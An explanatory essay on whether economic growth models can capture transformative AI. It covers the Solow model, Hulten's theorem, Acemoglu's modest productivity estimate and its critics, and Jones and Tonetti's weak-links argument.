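# Whether equilibrium growth models capture the productivity effects of transformative AI

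## What a growth model is and where equilibrium comes in

Economists use growth models to estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect production. These models are small sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its machines, workers and technology. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts of extra growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30% a year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) get nearly as wide a range from a single model, in which US growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075 under one set of numbers and income becomes infinite around 2060 under another.

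Economists call the infinity a singularity. It marks the date at which the equations stop describing anything, so it shouldn't be taken literally. But the spread is real, and much of it concerns transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work people now do, or to change economic growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Whether growth models can capture the effects of such a technology depends partly on what "equilibrium" means, and economists use the word in two ways. The simplest growth model is enough to show the difference.

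### Production, productivity and the Solow model

At the centre of any growth model is a production function, an equation for how much output Y an economy gets from its capital K (machines, buildings, software) and its labour L. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third today, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour cannot explain. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers are spread over twice the equipment.

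Economists measure TFP growth as a remainder. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and the labour force by 1%. With α at a third, capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and labour for two thirds of a point, which leaves 1.33 points for TFP. That remainder reflects better technology, but also better management and measurement errors.

Most later work starts from the model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956 in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. Solow wanted to fix a problem in an earlier theory by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which each machine needed a fixed number of workers. Steady growth in their theory required the saving rate to equal the capital-output ratio times the growth rate of the labour force. Nothing in the theory made this equality hold, and without it either unemployment or a labour shortage would keep growing.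 Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that someone who knew capitalism only from this literature would have expected to find it in ruins.

His repair was to let firms use more or less capital per worker. Households save a fixed share s of output and invest it, and the labour force grows at rate n. Write k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then

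change in k = s · f(k) − n · k

The first term is new capital per worker. The second is the capital that new workers need to be as well equipped as existing workers. Because each extra machine adds less output than the one before it, f(k) flattens out as k rises, while n · k rises in a straight line. Saving therefore exceeds what new workers need when k is low and falls short when k is high, so k moves toward the one level at which the two terms match. From then on output and capital grow at constant rates, which is called a balanced growth path, and a war or an investment boom moves the economy off it only temporarily.

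With steady TFP growth at rate g, the path is steeper but of the same kind, and capital and output both grow at n + g/(1−α). (Solow mistakenly printed a lower rate for output. If households save a fixed share of output, capital can grow steadily only if output grows at the same rate.) With the numbers above, both grow at 1% + 1.33%/(2/3), or 3% a year.

If households now double their saving from 9% of output to 18%, capital at first grows by 6% a year and output by 4%. But as capital rises from three years' worth of output towards six, each addition raises output by less, and growth falls back to its original 3%. Income ends up about 41% higher than it would have been. Solow said in his lecture that the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends only on technological progress in the broadest sense, not on saving.

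A one-off improvement in technology works in the same way. If AI raised A by 10% and then did nothing more, output would rise by 10% at once and by about 15% in total after investment had caught up. Growth would then return to its old rate. The modest estimates of AI's effect rely on Hulten's theorem, which is a rule for calculating the size of such a one-off rise.

The model is appealing because it fits the record of the industrial era. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, lists two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957 and that growth theorists have tried to match ever since: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of that output. Trammell and Korinek also point out that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly over longer stretches of history,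 since world growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution.

### Markets that clear and economies that settle

In engineering and physics, an equilibrium is a point of rest. The balanced growth path is roughly that kind of equilibrium, because the economy settles there and returns if something disturbs it. Economists more often mean a market equilibrium, in which prices make supply equal demand, given what firms and households choose. In Solow's model, the wage and the rental price of capital adjust instantly, so everyone who wants work has it and every machine is in use. This is always true in the model, even when the economy is far from its balanced growth path.

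*Economic Growth Lecture 2* (Acemoglu 2009) defines equilibrium as the entire path of capital, output, consumption and prices, and the steady state as where that path may end up. *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6* (Acemoglu 2009) requires only that households do the best they can given prices and that all markets clear, so growth in equilibrium need not be constant or slow.

So a model can have market equilibrium without a balanced growth path, and the oldest example is in Solow's paper of 1956. He tried the production function

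Y = (a√K + √L)²

in which capital replaces labour more easily than in the Cobb–Douglas case. Each extra machine still adds less than the last, but its contribution never drops below a². Suppose a is 0.5, households save 20% of output and the labour force grows by 1% a year. Saving alone then keeps capital growing by more than 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, a year for ever, with no technological progress whatever. Capital per worker climbs without limit. Workers' share of income, which in this case is 1/(a√k + 1), shrinks towards zero, although the wage itself keeps rising. Every market clears throughout.

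Growth in Solow's example slows towards a constant 5%. If the machines also keep improving, so that a rises every year, the growth rate keeps rising too and never settles at a constant. Many recent models of AI work this way. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a profit-maximising firm rents capital and labour at market prices, and they describe the allocation as a competitive equilibrium, yet their more dramatic simulation ends in infinite income. The claim that equilibrium models cannot produce an explosion therefore holds only if "equilibrium" means a balanced growth path, and whether a model has one depends on its production function and on where technology comes from.

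Models that assume market clearing, with prices always balancing supply and demand, do however leave out slumps and involuntary unemployment. Solow considered this the main gap in his own work, and said in 1987 that growth theory still needed a theory of what happens away from the equilibrium path. He did not think an economy would just rejoin its old path after a bad decade, because firms would have built fewer factories and some people would have been out of work for years. He was more critical of models that treat the whole economy as one immortal, far-sighted consumer, since they rule out all market failures by assumption. These objections matter for how rough a transition to advanced AI might be, but have little bearing on whether growth can accelerate.

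### What "self-correcting" means

When economists call an economy self-correcting, they usually have particular mechanisms in mind. One is diminishing returns to capital, shown in Solow's diagram, which stop a burst of investment from continually generating more investment. Another works through prices, and its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If the price of machine-made goods falls by 1% relative to handmade ones, and buyers respond by using 2% more of them relative to handmade ones, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

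The effect of σ on growth is easiest to see with two equally important tasks, say writing software and installing it in hospitals. Let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of each that get done, and let output be

Y = [½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Both tasks and output start at 1. Then the first task becomes a hundred times more plentiful while the second stays the same.

| σ | Output afterwards | Share of spending that goes to the plentiful task |
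|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 91% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 99% |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the quantity of one task relative to another cuts its relative price ten-thousandfold, so relative spending on it falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. The fast-improving activity becomes a small part of the economy, and further progress in it adds little to overall growth. Computers are the usual example. Stanford (2026), a set of slides on Jones and Tonetti's work, charts information technology's share of US value added and attributes to rapidly falling prices the fact that this share is small even though the industry's products are everywhere. With σ above one, the fast-improving activity instead comes to dominate spending, and its growth rate gradually becomes the growth rate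 of the whole economy.

Economists describe the last mechanism, the movement of workers, with a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and firms use either people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's version, firms compare what a machine produces per dollar of rent with what a worker produces per dollar of wages for each task. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with σ below one, so every task is essential. Much confusion about AI comes from conflating these two facts. For example, even if a machine can completely replace a translator, it doesn't follow that more translation can replace nursing.

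When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that remain. Trammell and Korinek show that, in a model with many equally important tasks, halving the share that only people can do doubles the labour available for each of those tasks. Because those tasks limit output, the extra labour raises production and, if capital is plentiful, wages. In a survey of research on automation, Restrepo distinguishes a productivity effect, in which goods become cheaper to make, from a displacement effect, in which some workers lose the tasks they were paid for. He finds broad support in the data for the displacement effect.

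In the simplest models, displaced workers move to new jobs instantly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), they have to search for jobs in other occupations, which takes time, and unemployment rises while they search.

Each of these mechanisms relies on something staying scarce. Returns to capital diminish because labour does not increase along with the machines. Falling prices shrink a sector's share only when people still want things the sector cannot replace. Displaced workers need tasks to move to. If machines could do every task, human labour would no longer be the scarce input, and only something like land or energy could replace it. Most of the dispute over explosive growth is about how close AI will bring the economy to that situation, and how soon.

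### Where new technology comes from

In the Solow model technology improves at a constant rate and nobody in the model causes it. For a question about AI that is a serious limitation, because one of the things AI may do is research. Later models therefore add an ideas production function, an equation that gives the growth rate of technology for a given research effort. A general form is

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

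where R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many people: if it is below one, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Solow's assumption, which economists call exogenous growth, removes R and A from the right-hand side and leaves a constant. An economist can use the model to ask what would happen if AI raised that constant, but the model cannot generate the increase itself.

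Paul Romer's 1990 model makes growth fully endogenous, meaning that it results from choices within the model. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, unlike a machine, so a single discovery raises productivity everywhere. In Romer's version, β is zero and λ is one, so a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

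That prediction has aged badly. Trammell and Korinek note that technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown enormously. Charles Jones, the same Jones as in Jones and Tonetti, answered in 1995 with what economists now call semi-endogenous growth, in which β is above zero. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more researchers. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which gives

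growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Trammell and Korinek cite a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that value, the research workforce has to grow by 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. A single doubling of the workforce temporarily speeds up progress and leaves technology 26% better than it would otherwise have been, much as extra saving does for output in the Solow model. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows towards zero.

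The historical data determine only the ratio of λ to β, not the two numbers separately. This weakness in the estimate matters a great deal for AI. Both exponents may be large, in which case ideas get much harder to find but extra researchers help a lot. Or both may be close to zero, in which case ideas get no harder to find but extra researchers contribute almost nothing, because research has to proceed one experiment after another. Trammell and Korinek point out that both accounts fit a century of steady growth. But once AI can supply a hundred million additional researchers, they would transform the pace of discovery under the first account and barely change it under the second.

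Until now R has depended on population. If machines can do research, it depends on how many machines the economy can build, and better technology lets the economy build more of them. Whether this feedback leads to explosive growth or fades depends on its strength relative to β.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth the rate stays the same: an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it is. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the size of the economy. A simple way to write this is

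growth rate = g₀ · (Y/Y₀)^ε

where g₀ is today's growth rate, Y₀ is today's output and ε is the strength of the feedback. With ε at 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Solving the equation gives output at time t:

Y = Y₀ · (1 − ε·g₀·t)^(−1/ε)

The bracket shrinks to zero and output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(ε·g₀). With g₀ at 3% and ε at 0.5, this takes about 67 years, and most of the growth comes near the end.

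| Years from now | Growth rate | Output, hyperbolic (today = 1) | Output, constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 7 |

The growth rate doubles each time the remaining wait halves. For the first couple of decades, the two economies would be hard to tell apart in ordinary statistics.

The date is also very sensitive to both inputs. If growth starts at 20% a year instead of 3%, the wait falls from 67 years to 10. If growth starts at 3% but ε is 0.1, the wait is 333 years. So a proof that a model has a singularity is not evidence that anything unusual will happen this century.

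When ε is zero, the formula gives exponential growth. When ε is negative, growth slows as the economy expands, as technology growth does in Jones's 1995 model if the number of researchers stays fixed. The formula does not cover a case between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year. That rate eventually passes any limit, but output is finite at every date.

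In the strict sense, "explosive growth" covers both kinds of endless acceleration. Some authors use the phrase more loosely. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it for growth in gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the usual pace, whether or not the rate keeps rising.

Davidson also gives a reason to think ε could be positive. He argues that world growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because higher output increased every input to production, including people. More food supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback stopped when richer societies began to have fewer children. Machines that can do human work would restore it, because an economy can turn output into machines far faster than it can raise children.

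## The case for modest gains

The best-known forecast of small gains from AI contains no feedback of that kind. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) puts the rise in TFP at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, accepts experiments in which AI tools made workers 14% to 40% more productive. But he argues that such tools will affect only a small part of what the economy does in the next decade, so even large savings there will be small relative to the whole economy.

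### Hulten's theorem

The step from the part to the whole relies on a result that the American economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then do all its old bookkeeping and still have resources left over that are worth 0.5% of its output. If the people and computers that bookkeeping no longer needs can produce as much elsewhere as they used to earn, total output rises by about 0.5%. In general,

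change in TFP ≈ activity's share of the economy × cost saving in that activity

The formula can leave out where the spare workers go and how easily firms can swap one task for another, because moving spending between uses gains almost nothing. Firms that minimise their costs have already divided their spending so that the last dollar buys equally much in every use. Cheaper bookkeeping changes the best division a little, and firms gain something by adjusting to it. But a saving one tenth as large brings an adjustment gain only one hundredth as large, which is why the theorem is accurate for small changes.

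The theorem also requires an efficient economy. A monopolist that keeps its prices well above its costs employs too few people, so an extra worker there would produce more than they are paid. In an economy with many such firms, the gain from AI would depend on whether the workers it freed up moved to those firms.

Hulten was mainly interested in economies where firms buy from one another. If a saving applies to everything an industry uses, including what it buys from other firms, the right weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP. These weights add up to more than 100% across industries, because steel counts once when the mill sells it and again when the carmaker sells the car. If the saving applies only to the industry's own labour and capital, the right weight is its share of GDP.

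### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu uses a task-based model in which AI can raise productivity in four ways: taking over tasks that people do now, helping people do their tasks better, improving what machines already do, or creating new tasks. His estimate covers the first two, which he treats as savings on existing work. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) sets out the numbers he multiplies together.

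He starts with the tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, which economists call "exposed" tasks. His source is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in American jobs by how much language models could help with them. Exposed tasks come to 19.9% of GDP.

Firms won't use AI for a task merely because it is possible. Maja Svanberg and colleagues compared the cost of computer-vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save, and found that American firms would profit from automating only 23% of the vision tasks studied. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6% of GDP (0.199 × 0.23) for AI to affect within ten years.

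He puts the saving on labour in these tasks at 27%, the average of two experiments. Customer service workers given an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month, and professionals given ChatGPT for writing tasks gained 40%. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%, because he considered the task too narrow.

Finally, AI saves on wages but not on offices or equipment. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labour lowers their total cost by about 15%. The whole calculation is

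0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

or 0.7% over the decade, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. The draft of April 2024 had 0.71%, according to the abstract in a blog post, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The published 0.66% is what the same multiplication gives with a labour share of about 0.53.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment. *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh's summary of the paper for MIT's business school, gives Acemoglu's figure for the GDP gain as about 1.1%, with a maximum of 1.8%. The Solow model gives nearly the same central figure. If capital's share of income is a third, a 0.71% rise in TFP eventually raises output by 0.71% divided by two thirds, or 1.07%.

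Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where an action leads directly to an outcome and anyone can check whether the outcome is good. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder to learn, because the right decision depends on many details of the case and there may be no objective record of successful diagnoses for a model to learn from. He expects smaller savings on tasks like this, so he lowers his ceiling to 0.53%. The reduction is moderate, equivalent to a fifth of the affected work gaining nothing.

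Walsh reports two further reasons for caution in the paper. Large companies do most of the investing in AI, while small and medium-sized firms do much of the work it could help with. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool, and reorganising costs money in the early years.

### The same sum with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's formula and get 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his figure. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group, also uses it in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The paper projects that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035, a little over twice Acemoglu's ceiling. The formula simply multiplies its inputs together, so it is easy to find which ones cause the differences.

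| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's: 20% exposed, 23% profitable, 27% saving | 0.7% |
| The same, but 40% exposed (Arnon) | 1.4% |
| The same, but 60% exposed (Aghion and Bunel) | 2.1% |
| The same, but 50% profitable (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.5% |
| The same, but 40% saving (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.0% |
| All three of Aghion and Bunel's changes | 6.8% |

Exposure matters most, and estimates of it differ partly because Acemoglu and Arnon read the same scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by whether AI could do none, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of the task, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon argues that Acemoglu mistook these scores for the share of each task that AI could do. Because Acemoglu counts only tasks with a share above one half, this reading excluded the whole 50–90% group, which scored 0.5. Arnon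 includes that group at 70%, raises the 90–99% group from 75% to 95%, and estimates that 40% of GDP is exposed. Using the original scores as weights, which also gives some credit to tasks of which AI could do less than half, gives 38%.

Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. It is less certain whether that reading doubles the real savings, because someone still has to do the remaining third of a task and check the rest.

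The 60% raises Aghion and Bunel's estimate more than any other input, and it is also the least secure. It comes from work at the International Monetary Fund by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of at individual tasks. This is a much looser test, because a job may depend heavily on abilities that AI has without AI being able to do any part of it faster. The 60% is also a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. They then multiply it by savings that experimenters measured on writing, programming and customer service, where language models do especially well.

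Aghion and Bunel's criticism of the 23% figure for profitable tasks is stronger. That figure reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. The study itself, by Svanberg and colleagues, estimates that if costs fall by about 22% a year, as the price of computing has done, the profitable share will reach roughly 50% within a decade, which is the figure Aghion and Bunel use. If costs halve each year, the share will reach about 80%.

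To estimate the saving on labour, they put the programming experiment back in and use the customer service workers' gain after several months, about 25%, instead of the first month's 14%. This raises the average to 40%. But they treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in costs, which is slightly too generous because a worker who does 25% more in an hour costs only 20% less per unit of work. Arnon averages a longer list of studies, with gains of about 10% to 55%, and gets 25%, which he expects to rise to 40% over the coming decades.

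Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year when they set every input at the bottom of the range they find in the literature, and 1.24 when they set every input at the top. The formula alone therefore hardly narrows the range of possible gains.

*Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 working paper by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a more detailed economic model and estimates a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. They assume, roughly, that AI can help with 30% of tasks, that firms will automate a fifth of those, and that the cost of the automated tasks will fall by 30%. Multiplying these figures gives 0.18 points a year, already more than twice Acemoglu's figure. They then add up the gains in a model of many industries that buy from and sell to one another. In a later version, Filippucci,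 Gal and Schief (2025) raise the range to 0.3–0.9 points.

A model with separate industries can also account for whether people want more of what AI makes cheaper, which the simple product leaves out. Filippucci and colleagues point out in a 2025 presentation that large gains in coding or translation may add less to overall productivity if demand for them doesn't grow. The gains also depend on which industries a country has. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States and the United Kingdom gain most because they specialise in finance and information services and adopt AI more widely. In its estimates, some other G7 countries gain up to 50% less.

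Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect without task data, by comparing AI with earlier technology booms. Productivity growth in Europe was about 1.3 points higher during the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War, and in the United States it was about 0.8 points higher during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s than in the preceding decade. If AI resembles either boom, it will raise productivity growth by a similar amount. This is only an analogy, but it is a useful check because it includes the gains from reorganised factories and new products, which a task-by-task estimate misses. Even this more generous method gives an effect far smaller than transformative AI would have.

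In all these estimates the extra growth is temporary. In Arnon's projection, the most detailed, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030. Its contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then falls as firms run out of profitable uses. By 2075 TFP is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI. After that, growth stays just under 0.04 points faster, but only because the industries that use AI most were already improving faster than others and now make up more of the economy.

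### Are the inputs out of date?

The ratings of exposed tasks date from 2023, and the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. Acemoglu's forecast runs for ten years, so he has to assume that later systems wouldn't give very different results. His estimate multiplies the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving, so if better AI doubled all three, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5.6% over the decade.

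Arnon's work suggests that one reply is that businesses adopt technology slowly, however good it is. He compares generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each of those four launched, 40–50% of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI seems to be spreading somewhat faster, with 26% of American workers using it on the job in late 2024. Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor.

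This reply is about timing, though, so it defends only forecasts that cover a fixed period. It gives no reason to think the eventual gain will be small. Acemoglu's point about hard-to-learn tasks would, but it is a claim about what AI can learn, and better systems could prove it wrong.

According to Walsh, Acemoglu writes that his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks within ten years or were better at discovering things such as new drugs and materials. He also thinks companies could get much more from AI if they aimed it at giving reliable information to electricians, nurses and teachers instead of at humanlike conversation. So he and his critics largely agree on how the calculation works and disagree mostly about the inputs.

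### New products, better machines and faster research

Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. Acemoglu sets aside improvements to work that machines already do, on the grounds that generative AI affects quite different tasks from earlier automation. That is plausible for chatbots but less so for the underlying technology, since engineers use the same kind of neural network to train robots, steer cars and detect credit card fraud. Much of the growth of the late nineteenth century came from cheaper steel and better machine tools, which mostly improved processes that were already mechanical.

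He leaves out new tasks and products for another reason. He accepts that they could add to GDP, but some of them would be harmful, such as algorithms that manipulate people online. Using research on social media, he estimates that harmful new tasks might raise GDP by 2% while lowering people's welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. This is a fair warning against treating GDP as a measure of welfare, but it is a weak reason to leave new products out of a productivity estimate, because he does not estimate the effect of the good ones, and new tasks were a major source of growth in his own earlier work with Pascual Restrepo. Arnon says his projection does not cover new products and tasks, or changes in quality, which could be positive or negative.

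The largest omission is AI's effect on research. If AI speeds up discovery, TFP rises in every task that uses the discoveries, including tasks that AI cannot do. Acemoglu thinks large advances of this sort are unlikely to matter within ten years. Aghion and Bunel are less sure. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, but add that researchers still have to test millions of candidate materials in the laboratory. In their account, automating production raises growth temporarily, while automating research could raise it permanently. They don't quantify the effect of automating research, and say their estimate of 0.68 points may therefore be a lower bound. They also see a risk that growth will be lower, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new competitors.

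Leaving out research was reasonable for a ten-year forecast made in 2024, but when the question is whether AI could transform growth at all, that omission matters far more than any of the four inputs.

### When the change is large

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and some critics suspect that it misses a large effect. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extend the analysis to larger changes. The main complication is that an activity's share of the economy changes as the activity gets cheaper. The share shrinks if the elasticity of substitution σ is below one and grows if σ is above one. Baqaee and Farhi find that this kind of correction roughly triples the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks, because oil was hard to replace and its share of spending rose with its price.

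The table below gives the exact rise in output for two cases, assuming that tasks are equally easy to substitute for one another and that spare workers and machines move freely to other tasks. In the first, tasks making up 4.6% of the economy get 14.4% cheaper, as in Acemoglu's published estimate. In the second, tasks making up 40% of the economy get 90% cheaper.

| σ | 4.6% of the economy, 14.4% cheaper | 40% of the economy, 90% cheaper |
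|---|---|---|
| Share × saving | 0.66% | 36% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.67% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.69% | 89% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.72% | 151% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 360% |

The approximation makes little difference in Acemoglu's case. The estimate stays between 0.67% and 0.77% for σ from 0 to 2, and is only about 1% at σ = 5. Unless tasks are almost perfect substitutes, his estimate can be far too low only if its inputs are wrong or it leaves out something important. For a large change, however, the simple product is far too low. Firms could keep their old mix of tasks and save 36% of their costs, which would let them produce 56% more with the same resources, and any change they made to the mix would raise output further. The size of that further gain depends almost entirely on σ, which is why σ is central to the weak-link models of slower growth.

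People who apply this reasoning informally often switch between the two cases without noticing. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, argues that AI will disappoint because manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20%. If σ is one, the gain would be closer to 15%. But either gain is more than twenty times Acemoglu's ceiling, and spread over a decade it would add well over a percentage point a year to growth.

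The sum also has an upper limit. Suppose AI could do every task, every firm found it profitable, and labour costs fell to zero. The first three inputs would all be 100%, and the product would equal labour's share of costs, 57%. This enormous saving would happen only once. The theorem would have stopped applying well before then, because it treats a saving as a gain only if the freed workers have something else useful to do.

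## The case for slow acceleration

Workers who leave an activity that has become cheaper usually find other work, but often in jobs where productivity grows slowly. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol used this fact to explain why concerts, schooling and medical care keep getting more expensive. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now produces many times more goods. Orchestras still have to pay enough to keep musicians from taking other jobs, so concert tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

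It can also slow growth. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services. Output per worker rises by 4% a year in goods and not at all in services, and people always want the two in equal amounts. Growth starts at 2% a year. To keep the amounts equal, workers have to move from goods to services, and after 50 years only 12% of all workers still make goods. Growth has then fallen to 0.5%, even though output per worker in goods still rises by 4% a year.

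Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to AI, which they describe as capital replacing labour in a widening range of tasks. They argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good machines become at everything else. They also use their model to suggest why growth has not died away as it does in the example. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and output can grow steadily. Explosive growth is possible in the model only if machines take over everything, including research.

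Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, try to quantify this argument. They call the essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, contains the fullest account, though they warn on the title page that the numbers may change.

### If machines had no limits

One of their calculations supposes that machines can do certain tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stays the same. Call the amount of those tasks U and the amount of all other tasks R. Output is then

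Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a · U^((σ−1)/σ) + b · R^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b are constants. In a competitive market, each term on the right makes up the same fraction of the total as those tasks do of spending: s for the U term and 1−s for the R term. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the U term shrinks to zero as U becomes infinite. The right-hand side falls to 1−s of its old value, and solving for output gives

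new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software raises GDP by about 2%. (The 2% is based on the industry that sells software. Programmers at a bank count as part of banking.)

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, accounts for one third of GDP, or half of all labour income. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in all this work raises GDP by 19% (printed as 18% in the paper). At σ = 0.5, the gain is 50%.

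These gains look tiny partly because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could look after patients or repair houses. In the extreme case, the freed resources are as useful in the remaining tasks as the resources already there, so R also rises by a factor of 1/(1−s) and the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ).

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ | Gain if freed workers do nothing | Gain if they are equally useful elsewhere |
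|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive work | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The real gain would fall between the last two columns, because many accountants would make poor electricians and the new electricians would need tools. But a gain of 78% spread over 20 years would add almost three percentage points a year to growth, more than doubling the American rate. The full model does let workers move between tasks, so the 18% figure is a poor guide to what the theory of weak links implies.

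The formula shows that a one-off improvement, even an infinite one, brings a finite gain when σ is below one. If machines had no limits in tasks making up 95% of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3. To keep growing quickly, the economy would have to automate part of the remaining 5%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of this limit. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

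### What machines have contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much past growth came from machines taking on new tasks. Their answer depends on the fact that a firm gains almost nothing at first when it replaces workers with machines, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people. Suppose a bank replaces a clerk with a computer system that costs just as much. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, after 20 years the system costs about half as much as the clerk would have.

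To measure this, they needed to know when firms automated each task. Official statistics do not record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did at various dates. The estimates averaged 33% across tasks for American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

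Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital, and conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Setting aside rising education, people seem to have hardly improved at all. This is plausible, since a graduate without a computer probably writes essays about as well today as in 1950.

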